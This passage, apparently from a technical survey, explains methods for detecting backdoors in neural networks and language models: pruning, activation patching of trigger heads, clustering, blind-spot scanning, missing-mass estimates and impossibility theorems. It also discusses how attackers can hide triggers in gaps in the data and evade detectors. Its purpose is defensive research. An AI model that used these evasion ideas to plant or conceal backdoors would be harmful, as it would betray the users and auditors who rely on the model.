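The first units the defence removed were usually inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. It then removed those that mainly served the backdoor, and finally those needed for clean inputs. The backdoors stopped working after the defence had removed between 68 and 82 per cent of the units in the layer. When the researchers allowed accuracy to fall by about 4 per cent, the success rate dropped from 99 per cent to zero for the face backdoor, from 77 to 13 per cent for the speech backdoor, and from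 98 to 35 per cent for the traffic-sign backdoor.

The researchers then trained backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs used the same units. In the face-recognition network, about 84 per cent of the layer's units were inactive on both kinds of input. Removing them had no effect on the backdoor, and its success rate began to fall only after accuracy on ordinary faces had dropped below 23 per cent. In the speech network, lowering the backdoor's success rate to 13 per cent now reduced accuracy by 55 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

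Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can depend on how strongly a unit responds. A record of which units are on misses such a backdoor because a ReLU unit that is on can have any positive output. They add that a backdoor can work by turning off units that ordinary inputs turn on. The triggered input might then reach an activation pattern with no training examples, even though each unit on its own has plenty of support in the training data.

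Fine-pruning prunes the network and then trains it a little further on clean data. This worked better than pruning alone against both kinds of attack. It eliminated the face backdoors, reduced the speech backdoors' success rate to 2 per cent or less, and reduced the traffic-sign backdoors' rate to between 29 and 37 per cent. But retraining repairs a network without showing whether it had a backdoor. Finding inactive units doesn't show this either, because networks without backdoors also have many units that a defender can remove without much loss of accuracy. Bachl and colleagues could not remove their traffic backdoor by deleting little-used neurons, which is a further reason not to expect a backdoor to have units of its own.

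### Triggers that use ordinary language components

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor in a language model has its own attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. The study used Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had deliberately included harmless triggers in the training text. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

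The researchers identified the important heads by activation patching, which means copying a component's output from one run of the model into another and measuring the effect. To find the trigger heads, they copied outputs from runs with the real phrase into runs with fake Latin phrases of the same length. To find the ordinary language heads, they used no trigger and copied outputs from runs with French or German text into runs with English text. They then compared the ten most important heads of each kind.

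The Jaccard index measures the overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Across three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that the lists, with ten heads each, shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, half the heads on one list were also on the other. Ordinary French text also uses those shared heads, so counting how often each head is active on multilingual training data would give them high support. A triggered input is unusual because it combines English text with active French heads. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring heads with known functions for such signals, but warn that removing the heads could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

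The evidence that the shared heads matter is stronger for German than for French. Disabling them made the models noticeably worse at predicting German text, both with and without the trigger. Disabling them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because French made up so much of their training data that they fall back on it. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way. These models already switch languages, and a backdoor for an entirely new behaviour might need its own components.

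### Active paths

A unit that is often active on ordinary data can still be part of an unusual path through the network. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an active path as a chain of weights that connects an input feature to an output, either directly or through units that are on. It looks for backdoors that appear as unusually strong paths.

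Their method relies on the fact that, within each linear region, the network's total before the final activation function is a weighted sum of the input's features. If feature j of an input x has weight β_j, it contributes β_j × x_j to the decision. The researchers calculate every feature's contribution for every example, group examples with similar contributions into clusters, and compare each cluster with the largest one. A person then inspects the features that differ most.

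They tested the method on a small network with 121 input features that classifies records of network traffic. They used a packet header field called time to live as the trigger, as Bachl and colleagues had done. Its highest value in ordinary records was between 62 and 64, and the attack set it to 66. They added the trigger to 1 per cent of the data and labelled the malicious records among them as harmless. The network then recognised 91 per cent of malicious traffic without the trigger but only 5 per cent with it.

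Among the records that the network classified as harmless, the method found two main clusters. The smaller one had 3,233 records, all with a time-to-live value of 66, while only three records in the larger cluster had that value. Time-to-live was also the feature that differed most between the clusters, which led the researchers to the trigger.

To remove the backdoor, the researchers compared the weights that the two clusters used. For each record, their algorithm lists the weights that connect to active units. It then counts how many records share each set of weights and ignores sets that occur 50 times or fewer. Since the set depends on which units are active, this is very close to counting the support of linear regions. This presumably works here because the network is small and traffic records resemble one another much more than photographs do. The researchers then deleted the weights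 that the suspicious cluster used to connect the time-to-live feature to the first hidden layer. Afterwards, the network recognised 91 per cent of malicious traffic, with or without the trigger.

The detection step needs data that contains the trigger. A defender facing a planted backdoor has no such data and so would find no second cluster. The defender could instead store the counts from clean training data and flag any new input that activates a rare set of weights, but Høyheim and colleagues did not test that. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a backdoored network from one that relies too heavily on one feature.

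### Clusters in a hidden layer

A defender can also cluster the outputs of a hidden layer. Each training example becomes a point whose coordinates are the outputs of the layer's units. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes monitors that cluster these points and enclose each cluster in a box. A new input's support is the number of training examples in the box it falls into, or zero if it falls outside every box. A defender can instead measure the input's distance to the nearest training examples, which requires a threshold but no clusters.

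A clustering algorithm finds groups even where no real ones exist. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, explain that these groups can appear to differ greatly even when the population is uniform. Testing those differences on the same data overstates the evidence, because the algorithm chose the groups to be different. The active-paths method compares clusters on the same contributions it used to form them, so some feature will always stand out. In the traffic experiment, adding the suspected value to clean records changed the network's answers, which was stronger evidence than the cluster comparison.

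Triggered inputs can also fall in an ordinary cluster. In a second experiment, Høyheim and colleagues used a trigger with two features, the highest and lowest time to live. Of the 3,573 triggered records that the network classified as harmless, 430 (12 per cent) landed in the larger cluster, compared with about 0.1 per cent in the first experiment. That cluster had more than 38,000 records, so counting its members would make those 430 appear well supported.

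In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found a more complete overlap when they followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the text is French or English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but in most of the middle and later layers they gave triggered text a near-zero probability of being French. That probability rose back to almost 1 at the last layer.

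The trigger's signal was present at every layer. When the researchers corrupted the model's internal state at the text's final position, in any layer, the model stopped switching to French. A defender who grouped inputs by language in the middle layers would still put triggered text with ordinary English, where support from the training data is high.

A different division of those layers might still separate the two. The probes test for the difference between French and English, and the trigger's signal must differ from ordinary English in some other way or it couldn't change the output. Kulumba and colleagues propose that the signal lies at right angles to the difference between the languages. They concede that this difference has no stable direction in the layers where the signal is best hidden, so the geometric explanation is less certain than the overlap.

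The same experiments show that a backdoor can respond to more inputs than the exact trigger phrase. The model switched to French at least 96 per cent of the time for five of the six orders of the three Latin words, and 70 per cent of the time for the sixth, the complete reversal. If the training text contained the phrase in only one order, a defender who counted exact phrases would find no support for the other five, even though they also activate the backdoor.

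### Decision regions in the input space

The defender can divide inputs by the label the network gives them, which doesn't require looking inside the network. A decision region is the set of all inputs with the same label. Decision regions alone are too coarse to be useful, because a stop sign that the network misclassifies as a speed-limit sign is in the same region as thousands of real speed-limit signs. The defender still needs to find the part of the region that belongs to the backdoor.

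Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, describe the shape of that part for triggers that overwrite fixed positions in an input. A mask m has a 1 at each position the trigger covers and a 0 elsewhere, and t contains the trigger's values. Stamping the trigger on an input x gives

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t,

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position. In an input with three numbers (x, y, z), a trigger might set z to a fixed value z_t and leave x and y alone. Every stamped input then lies on the plane z = z_t. If the trigger always works, the whole plane has the attacker's label.

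In the paper's general theorem, a backdoor corresponds to exactly one hyperplane if the attack always succeeds and no other trigger exists. This hyperplane is the set of inputs x that satisfy Ax = b, where A is a matrix with the mask on its diagonal, t is the trigger, and b = At. An input satisfies the equation if it has the trigger's value at every masked position. Strictly, this set is a hyperplane only if the trigger covers one position. A trigger that covers four pixels of a 784-pixel image gives a flat set with 780 dimensions, whereas a hyperplane would have 783.

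The condition that no other trigger exists is too strong if taken literally. Overwriting an entire image with an ordinary photograph of a dog also produces the label "dog", so it is another trigger under the definition. The first part of the argument doesn't need this condition, since stamped inputs lie on the flat set whatever else the network does. *Neural Network Trojans Analysis and Mitigation from the Input Domain* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, also covers imperfect attacks. If an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the backdoor's real region covers about 90 per cent of the theoretical one.

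A plane has no thickness, so if inputs can take any value, practically no training example will lie exactly on such a plane. The same is true of almost every harmless plane, so the defender has to count examples within some distance of the plane, and the result depends on that distance. The theorem also covers only triggers that overwrite fixed positions. A sticker that appears in a different part of each photograph gives a different plane for each position, and a trigger that bends the whole image may not give one at all.

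Searching for these planes directly is too slow for large models, according to the earlier version. Wang and colleagues therefore look for units whose ReLU is almost always on or almost always off, which makes part of the network behave linearly. During training, their defence removes examples that produce unusual values in those units and resets the units. On average, backdoor attacks succeeded 55 times less often than against undefended networks. The defence works on poisoned backdoors when the defender controls training. For a planted backdoor, only the geometry is useful. It shows that a small patch can give the attacker control of a very large set of inputs that contains no training examples.

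### Searching for blind spots

In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024) present TRODO, a method that searches for a backdoor's region without knowing its shape. They suggest that backdoors create "blind spots", places outside the training distribution where the network is as confident as it is on familiar inputs. TRODO measures how easily unfamiliar images can reach a blind spot.

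1. The defender makes unfamiliar images by heavily distorting some clean training images, or by distorting images from another dataset if no training images are available.
2. For each image, the defender records the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its top label.
3. An optimisation procedure changes the image slightly, within a fixed limit, to raise that confidence as far as possible.
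4. The defender averages the increase over all the images and flags the network if the average is well above what a clean network shows.

Small changes can also raise a clean network's confidence, so the limit in the third step matters. With ten labels, confidence on an unfamiliar image should start at about 0.1, and Mirzaei and colleagues set the limit at the smallest change that raises a clean network's average confidence to 0.5. A backdoored network's confidence should rise further with the same amount of change.

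The researchers tested TRODO on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and PubFig, a set of celebrity faces. For each dataset, half the networks were clean and half had one of eight kinds of backdoor. When the backdoor always led to the same label, TRODO classified 90.7 per cent of the networks correctly with some clean training images and 79.4 per cent with none. The best earlier method scored 79.3 per cent. When different labels had different targets, TRODO classified 87.5 per cent correctly with clean images and 79.2 per cent without them.

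Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was 96.8 per cent with photographs from a similar dataset and 78.7 per cent with pictures of clothing. Images close to the training data seem to need less change to reach a blind spot. A defender with the full training set therefore has an advantage, even though TRODO never counts examples.

Mirzaei and colleagues also trained backdoored networks to evade the test. In the worst case, average accuracy fell from 87.5 to 75.9 per cent. On the benchmark from the US intelligence programme that Reese and colleagues describe, accuracy ranged from 77 to 86 per cent in the first five rounds but was 61.3 per cent in round 11. Nearly half the benchmark's networks have backdoors, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

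*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes a later scanner that needs no inputs and examines only the weights of a network's final layer. The paper reports more than 97 per cent accuracy at about a millisecond per network, but it used its own benchmark, so the figure doesn't show how TRODO would perform on the same networks. Both are static detection methods, and a defender who gets a positive result from either still has to find out which inputs activate the backdoor.

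## Backdoors that look like ordinary gaps in the data

Unless the regions are very large, a clean training set leaves many of them empty, and an attacker can put a trigger in one of these. Ordinary inputs also land in empty regions, at a rate statisticians can estimate, and this happens often enough that false alarms would far outnumber detections of a rare attack.

### Why honest training leaves gaps

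A region can be empty by bad luck, and more data soon fills gaps like this.

Gaps in the data take much more data to fill when they involve rare combinations of common features. Suppose one road photograph in 10 is taken at night, one in 100 shows snow and one in 100 shows graffiti on the sign, and that these features occur independently. All three occur together in one photograph in 100,000, so a training set of 50,000 photographs has a 61 per cent chance of containing no example.

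Some regions stay empty however much data the developer collects, because the inputs in them never occur naturally. For example, no camera produces a picture of randomly coloured pixels, but anyone can create such a file and send it to a classifier.

Other inputs cannot occur where the data was collected but can occur where the model is used. Suppose a company tests a model on sensors that report three significant figures, then uses it with sensors that report four. In testing, a reading of 2.47 is entered as 2.470, and a reading of 2.473 cannot occur. If every last digit is equally likely, nine in ten readings in real use will be unlike any the company tested. An attacker who knew about the new sensors could plant a backdoor that responds to the fourth figure, and no test would activate it. The defender would get an alarm on 90 per cent of readings and would probably turn the alarm off after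 correctly identifying the sensors as the cause.

### Estimating the missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that a new ordinary input falls in an unsupported region. It looks impossible to measure, since the defender has no examples from those regions. Alan Turing's team found a way to estimate it while deciphering the Enigma code in the Second World War, and his co-worker I. J. Good later showed that the estimate has little bias, according to the short history in Maurer (2022), *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*. The Good-Turing estimate is

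missing mass ≈ (number of regions with exactly one training example) / m,

where m is the size of the training set. To see why it works, take one example out of the training set and treat it as a new input. It lands in an unsupported region exactly when it was the only example in its region. Doing this for each of the m examples in turn gives the formula.

With 50,000 training examples and 2,500 regions that contain exactly one each, the estimate is 2,500/50,000, or 5 per cent. The road-sign tree gives the same figure, because two of its leaves have one photograph each and 2/40 is also 5 per cent.

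The two estimates aren't equally reliable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an error bound for the Good-Turing estimate of 3√(ln(4/δ)/m) for m examples, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 2.8 percentage points for 50,000 examples and a useless 99 points for 40. The typical error is smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at no more than 0.617/m, which means a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.35 points for 50,000 examples. These are absolute errors, which can be large relative to a very small missing mass. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

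Like the 3/m rule for tree leaves, the formula assumes that the regions were fixed before the data was drawn. A defender with a trained network should therefore check the estimate by measuring how much of a clean holdout set lands in the network's unsupported regions.

The method also works for monitors that use distances instead of regions. Maurer proves that the share of training examples farther than some distance r from all the others estimates the probability that a new input will be farther than r from every training example. For m training examples, the root-mean-square error is at most √(7/m), or about 1.2 percentage points when m is 50,000.

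If the defender also flags regions with a single example, the share of ordinary inputs flagged rises by about twice the number of regions with exactly two examples, divided by the number of training examples, m. With 1,000 such regions and 50,000 training examples, the defender would flag another 4 per cent of ordinary inputs. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends this kind of estimate to inputs that only resemble a value seen a given number of times. For values seen once, the root-mean-square error with 50,000 examples is at most 2.2 percentage points, even when the neighbourhoods overlap.

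### False alarms for every attack

Suppose one input in a million carries the trigger, and the defender flags every input that reaches an unsupported region. With a missing mass of 5 per cent, a million inputs produce about 50,000 false alarms and one true alarm. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 139 hours to review them all, and might well lose concentration and miss the attack.

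Intrusion detection has the same problem. Axelsson shows in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector because real intrusions are so rare. In the example, the missing mass would have to be one in a million, instead of one in 20, for half the alarms to be real.

A coarser division reduces the missing mass. A region with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^m to the average missing mass, which is always less than 1/(em), where e is about 2.718. A division into 1,000 regions therefore has an average missing mass below 1,000/(em). With 50,000 examples, this limit is 0.74 per cent, which still allows 7,400 false alarms for every attack. Guaranteeing an average missing mass below one in a million would take about 370 million examples.

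Fifty thousand false alarms are far too many if a person has to review each one. But if the system can respond automatically, for instance by slowing the car down or running a second model, treating 5 per cent of inputs with extra caution may cause little trouble.

### Hiding a trigger among innocent gaps

A careful attacker would put the trigger in a region of typical size where a model without a backdoor would also have a gap, and would choose an unremarkable output for it. For example, a decision tree might have fixed questions and 1,000 empty leaves, meaning leaves that no training data reaches. Ordinary training gives each empty leaf the label of its nearest neighbour. The attacker picks one empty leaf and changes its label to another that many of the empty leaves have. If the leaf already has the label the attacker wants, the attacker can use that leaf without changing the tree.

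Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence the defender needs to identify the altered leaf. The odds against any particular leaf being the altered one start at 999 to 1. Each observation multiplies the odds in the leaf's favour by a likelihood ratio, which is how often altered leaves have the observed property divided by how often innocent empty leaves have it. To reach even odds, the defender needs a property, or a combination of properties, that is about 1,000 times as common in altered leaves as in innocent empty ones. If the attacker makes the altered leaf match innocent leaves on some property, the ratio for that property is 1 and the odds don't change. Depending on the division, some disguises leave no empty region at all.

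### Natural backdoors

Accidental gaps in the data can be as dangerous as planted ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary downloaded models for natural backdoors. A natural backdoor is a fixed change to the input, called a trigger, that makes a normally trained model give a wrong answer on most inputs, although a person would still give the right one. The search adjusts a candidate trigger until the model gives a chosen label, while penalizing large changes.

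Researchers found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model they tested. The best existing scanner they tried found 65. A patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture made one image classifier misclassify 94 per cent of 50,000 test photographs. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90 per cent of the test reviews.

The count is somewhat too high, because some of the triggers replace half of an image with part of another, and a model that answers "aeroplane" when half the picture is an aeroplane hasn't made much of a mistake. But responding to the patches and the stray word is clearly a fault.

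Most of these natural backdoors seem to come from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three networks and tried them on others with different architectures but the same training set. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70 per cent of the time. Another model trained on the same data may therefore have the same natural backdoor.

The researchers didn't count training examples, but film reviews with an irrelevant "tomatoes" are presumably rare, so counting would probably flag a natural backdoor as well as a planted one. Flagging both helps a defender who wants a safe system, since an attacker can exploit either, but a natural backdoor is a false alarm for a defender investigating whether a contractor tampered with the model.

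Runtime methods designed for planted or poisoned backdoors mostly missed natural backdoors. STRIP, for example, blends an input with clean images and flags it if the model's answer is unusually stable. With a threshold that rejected 1 per cent of clean images, STRIP caught more than 80 per cent of inputs with a natural patch trigger in only 3 of 20 models.

Researchers have kept finding such faults. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues showed that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a standard image classifier label it "tennis ball" whatever else it shows. Reese and colleagues reported natural trojans in 2026.

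### Size, shape, output and complexity

Many scanners look for small triggers, on the assumption that attackers want to avoid notice. But natural triggers can be smaller than deliberate ones. In one study, a natural patch covered 0.9 per cent of an image, compared with 4.6 per cent for a deliberate patch.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured how unreliable trigger size is as a sign of a backdoor, using models from the US intelligence programme's backdoor competition. The deliberate polygon triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. A scanner that searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels raised false alarms on more than 400 of 552 clean models. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, and a scanner with this false alarm rate caught every one of them, about one alarm in 73 would be correct. Published results often leave this problem out. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection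 as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) observes that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, with no false alarm rate for clean ones.

The shape of a trigger is slightly better evidence. In 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues found natural patches that worked 88 per cent of the time on average, but natural triggers that warp the whole image worked only 32 per cent of the time. A warp that reliably changes a network's answer is therefore suspicious, but an attacker can choose to use a patch instead.

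A wrong answer in a gap in the training data is weak evidence of a backdoor on its own, because clean models also give wrong answers there. EX-RAY checks whether ordinary differences between two classes explain the wrong answer.

1. The defender finds the smallest set of internal units whose values, when swapped between images of the two classes, make the network swap its answers.
2. The defender finds the corresponding set for plain images of one class and the same images with the suspected trigger.
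3. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that honestly distinguish the classes, and the defender treats it as natural.

One clean model had two classes of blue octagonal sign that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The scanner's "trigger" looked like the symbol, and the two sets of units had a lot in common. In the competition models, the check removed between 78 and 100 per cent of the scanner's false alarms, but missed backdoors rose by up to 30 per cent. The check is the most useful of these tests so far, though an attacker could evade it by building a trigger from the target class's features. Retraining on the same data shows more directly how a clean model behaves in a gap.

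A backdoor's extra complexity is harder to disguise, at least in principle. Ordinary training uses a decision tree's splits or a network's weights to fit examples, so a detailed exception for a region with no examples is suspicious. If the trigger is a random 40-bit string, a model that responds only to that string needs about 40 extra bits in its description to identify it. The depth test for decision trees applies this idea in practice.

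Forty bits are hard to detect in a neural network. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits to store, and no general procedure can find the shortest description of what it computes. The attacker may also need fewer bits if the network's existing features already recognise the trigger. Tao and colleagues found that fine-pruning, which removes little-used units, hardly affected natural backdoors because they rely on features the network learned for its normal work. A planted backdoor that used the same features could be equally hard to remove.

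### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no test can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data, so finding the backdoor is an ill-defined task. They support this with examples rather than a theorem.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The labels were still correct, but adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the trained model towards "cat". A model trained on an untouched dataset in which cats happened to wear hats would presumably behave the same way. Similarly, adding antlers to images from other classes makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer", even though no attacker has altered the training data.

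Khaddaj and colleagues then list what existing defences assume about poisoned data, and how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Triggered and clean examples form separate groups inside the network | An attacker who knows the defence can keep the groups together |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | A hat fits neither description |
| Triggered examples don't help the model on clean data | The attacker can leave the labels correct |
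| The features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can alter | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

The last of these is an assumption about support. If every useful feature had plenty of examples, a defender could ignore all rare features without losing accuracy. Real data have a long tail of rare but useful features, so ignoring them hurts accuracy.

The researchers instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k training examples have it. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more training example with the feature. A successful poisoned backdoor must be strong at some k, because the trigger has little effect when no training example has it and a large effect when many do.

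To test this, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. The assumption held for seven. In the eighth, so many training images had the trigger that adding one more made no difference, but the assumption held there too when they used smaller random subsets. They then removed the 10 or 20 per cent of images that looked most suspicious and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from between 11 and 76 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 or 3 percentage points.

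This defence can't find a planted backdoor, because there are no triggered examples to remove. The argument about natural features still applies, because an unusual response in a region without training data may also be a by-product of what the model learned elsewhere.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues prove a theorem about a setting in which a fair coin flip decides whether the N training examples are clean or an attacker has replaced a fraction γ of them, on average, with examples from a different distribution. The detector receives the trained model and some additional clean examples, and must decide whether the training data was altered, a question that random guessing gets wrong half the time.

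Pichler and colleagues require the attacker's distribution to differ substantially from the clean one. They measure this with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. They require it to be at least 1 − β, where β measures how much overlap they allow.

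Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite and β is above zero, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some backdoor on which it does no better than random guessing. This remains true when the detector is given the whole training set and the exact clean distribution, as long as it isn't given the attacker's distribution.

Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of a trillion values. An attacker secretly picks a billion of those values at random and replaces the entire training set with draws from them. The distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is 0.999, where the maximum is 1. But a sample of 1,000 from either distribution will almost certainly contain no repeats, and without repeats nothing distinguishes one sample from the other. The only evidence of the attack would be a repeated value, and the chance of one in the attacker's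 data is about 1 in 2,000. Counting how often each value appears doesn't help here, because almost every count is zero or one.

For a finite but large number K of possible examples, the theorem says that a universal detector with error probability α needs a training set of at least roughly

N = √(βK ln(1/(2α))).

Pichler and colleagues worked out the exact bound for several datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

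| Dataset | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10^3697 |
| MNIST | 10^942 |
| MNIST in pure black and white | 10^116 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^9 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10 |

They prove a similar limit for runtime detection. If half the cases are clean models with ordinary inputs and half are backdoored models with triggered inputs, no universal detector beats guessing when the number of possible inputs is infinite.

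The huge figures are less alarming than they look, because a universal detector must handle every possible clean distribution, including ones in which all arrangements of pixels are equally likely, which is far from true of real photographs. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a defence must make assumptions about the data or the attacker.

The theorem also concerns backdoors introduced by poisoned training data. Part of the proof relies on the fact that a detector with the training set can do at least as well as one with only the model, since it could train the model itself. That step fails when a backdoor is planted directly in the model, because training on the data wouldn't reproduce it.

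### Assumptions that make detection possible

Assuming that triggered and ordinary examples never overlap is sufficient, because β is then zero and the lower bound disappears. A defender who knew exactly which ordinary inputs were possible could flag everything else, and would miss a poisoned training set only if it contained none of the attacker's examples. The counting method relies on a weaker form of this assumption. The defender knows only which regions the training examples reached, and the missing mass is the error added by not knowing which other inputs are possible.

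Another is that there are few possible values. Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector with error probability α exists whenever

α > 2K exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²),

provided it knows the clean distribution. They don't apply this to divisions, but it fits them well, because a division replaces an enormous number of possible inputs with a manageable number of regions. Take K = 8, as in the road-sign tree, with α and β both 0.1. If the attacker replaces 10 per cent of the examples, about 20,000 examples are enough. If the attacker replaces 1 per cent, it takes about 2 million. With 1,000 regions and 10 per cent replaced, the formula asks for about 610 million.

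A more general condition comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that don't come from the ordinary distribution. The condition is that the possible pairs of clean and backdoored distributions are restricted enough that an algorithm can learn this task from clean samples, with an error that approaches the best possible for every pair. Pichler and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a detector with the training set and enough clean samples can do almost as well as one that knows both distributions exactly. We can't tell from the theorem which real data meet the condition.

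Christiano and colleagues instead restrict the attacker to a limited class of models and a random trigger, so the attacker cannot choose a convenient gap in the data to disguise the backdoor.

Grouping inputs into regions makes the statistics manageable, but it helps only if the trigger changes which region an input falls in. Otherwise, the attacker's distribution over regions can be identical to the clean one, in which case no amount of data will distinguish the two.

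## How the choice of division decides what can be detected

An input that looks unsupported under one division can look ordinary under another. A defender who may draw any region can draw one around a single new photograph. That region contains no training examples unless the exact photograph is in the training set, so every new photograph is suspect. If the defender instead uses the network's output labels as the regions, every region contains training examples, so no input is suspect.

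Useful divisions lie between these extremes, so some of their regions contain both training examples and other inputs. An attacker can hide a trigger among those other inputs.

### Two features that always agree

A hypothetical fire alarm has a smoke sensor, x1, and a heat sensor, x2, each of which is 1 when on and 0 when off. The two sensors agree in all 10,000 training records. The original model sounds the alarm when the smoke sensor is on. An attacker replaces this model with one that uses the heat sensor instead.

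| Smoke (x1) | Heat (x2) | Training records | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 1 | 5,000 | alarm | alarm |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | alarm | silent |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | silent | alarm |

Each model is a decision tree with one split and two leaves, and 5,000 records reach each leaf. The models give the same answer on every record. But a smouldering fire that makes smoke and little heat produces (1,0), and the backdoored model does not sound the alarm. That input reaches the "heat off" leaf along with 5,000 ordinary records, so the leaf's record count gives no sign of a problem.

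To see the gap, the defender has to divide the inputs by both sensors together. This gives four regions, two of them empty, and a runtime check would flag the smouldering fire. The check would flag the same fire if the original model were in use, because which regions are empty depends on the records, not the model. The records don't show which sensor the alarm should read, so the defender can't use them to decide whether anyone tampered with the alarm.

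This attack works only if the attacker can pick the trigger, as an arsonist could. In the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues, the trigger is a random ordinary input, and ordinary inputs never have one sensor on and the other off. The two models therefore give the same output on every possible trigger, so swapping them wouldn't count as a backdoor in that game.

The proof for decision trees doesn't cover the alarm either, because it assumes that all inputs are equally likely. If they were, the leaves "smoke on" and "heat off" would overlap on a quarter of inputs, and the two models would disagree on half of all inputs, which ordinary testing would reveal. In the actual records, the overlap has probability zero.

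Correlated features can make leaf counts fail to detect a backdoor even when the trigger is random. Suppose a machine has one main switch and a million small ones. In 10 per cent of ordinary inputs, the main switch is off and all the small ones are on. In the rest, the main switch is on along with one small switch chosen uniformly at random. The original model returns 1 when the main switch is on.

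Nine times in ten, a random trigger has the main switch on and one small switch on, say number 417. The attacker then builds a tree that reads only switch 417 and returns 1 when it is off. This tree agrees with the original on every ordinary input except the trigger. The trigger reaches the leaf "417 on", which also receives the 10 per cent of inputs with all the small switches on, so the leaf has about 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples.

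Dividing by pairs of switches doesn't help the defender here. The region "main on, 417 on" is almost certainly empty, but so is the matching region for nearly every other small switch, and the defender would flag about 89 per cent of ordinary inputs. This example rules out rejecting inputs that reach rare leaves, the simplest way to extend the depth test to correlated inputs, but a more sophisticated test could still work.

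### What a finer division costs

If pairs of features can expose a gap that single features hide, the defender might as well check triples, or groups of ten. The cost depends on how many examples there are to go round. Suppose an input has 100 yes-or-no features, each independent of the others and on half the time, and the training set has 10,000 examples. A group of t features has 2^t possible patterns, and each pattern is a region with probability 2^(−t). Over all possible groups, the expected number of empty regions is

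C(100, t) × 2^t × (1 − 2^(−t))^10,000.

| Features in each group | Regions | Expected number of empty regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,800 | practically 0 |
| 8 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 0.0005 |
| 9 | 9.7 × 10^14 | 3 million |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1 trillion |

False alarms increase abruptly between groups of eight and groups of ten. With groups of eight, the defender can check every pattern and expect practically no false alarms. With groups of ten, each new input belongs to 17 trillion regions, one for each group, and about a billion of them are empty, so a defender who flagged any input with an unsupported pattern would flag every input.

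A single group of ten features avoids this problem. It has 1,024 regions, and only about 6 in 100,000 ordinary inputs land in an empty one. But a defender who checks only one group has to guess which features the attacker used.

More data helps up to a point. By the union bound, about 43,000 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that no ten-feature region is empty. Each additional feature roughly doubles the number needed, so groups of 20 features need about 69 million examples.

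Software testers already measure gaps of this kind. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of t feature values that appear in a dataset. If all four combinations of the fire alarm's sensors are valid, its records have full one-way coverage and 50 per cent two-way coverage. The paper also describes set difference coverage, the share of combinations in one dataset that another dataset lacks. This second measure suits a defender better because comparing new inputs with the training data doesn't require a list of every valid combination.

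### How much data fills every region of a given shape
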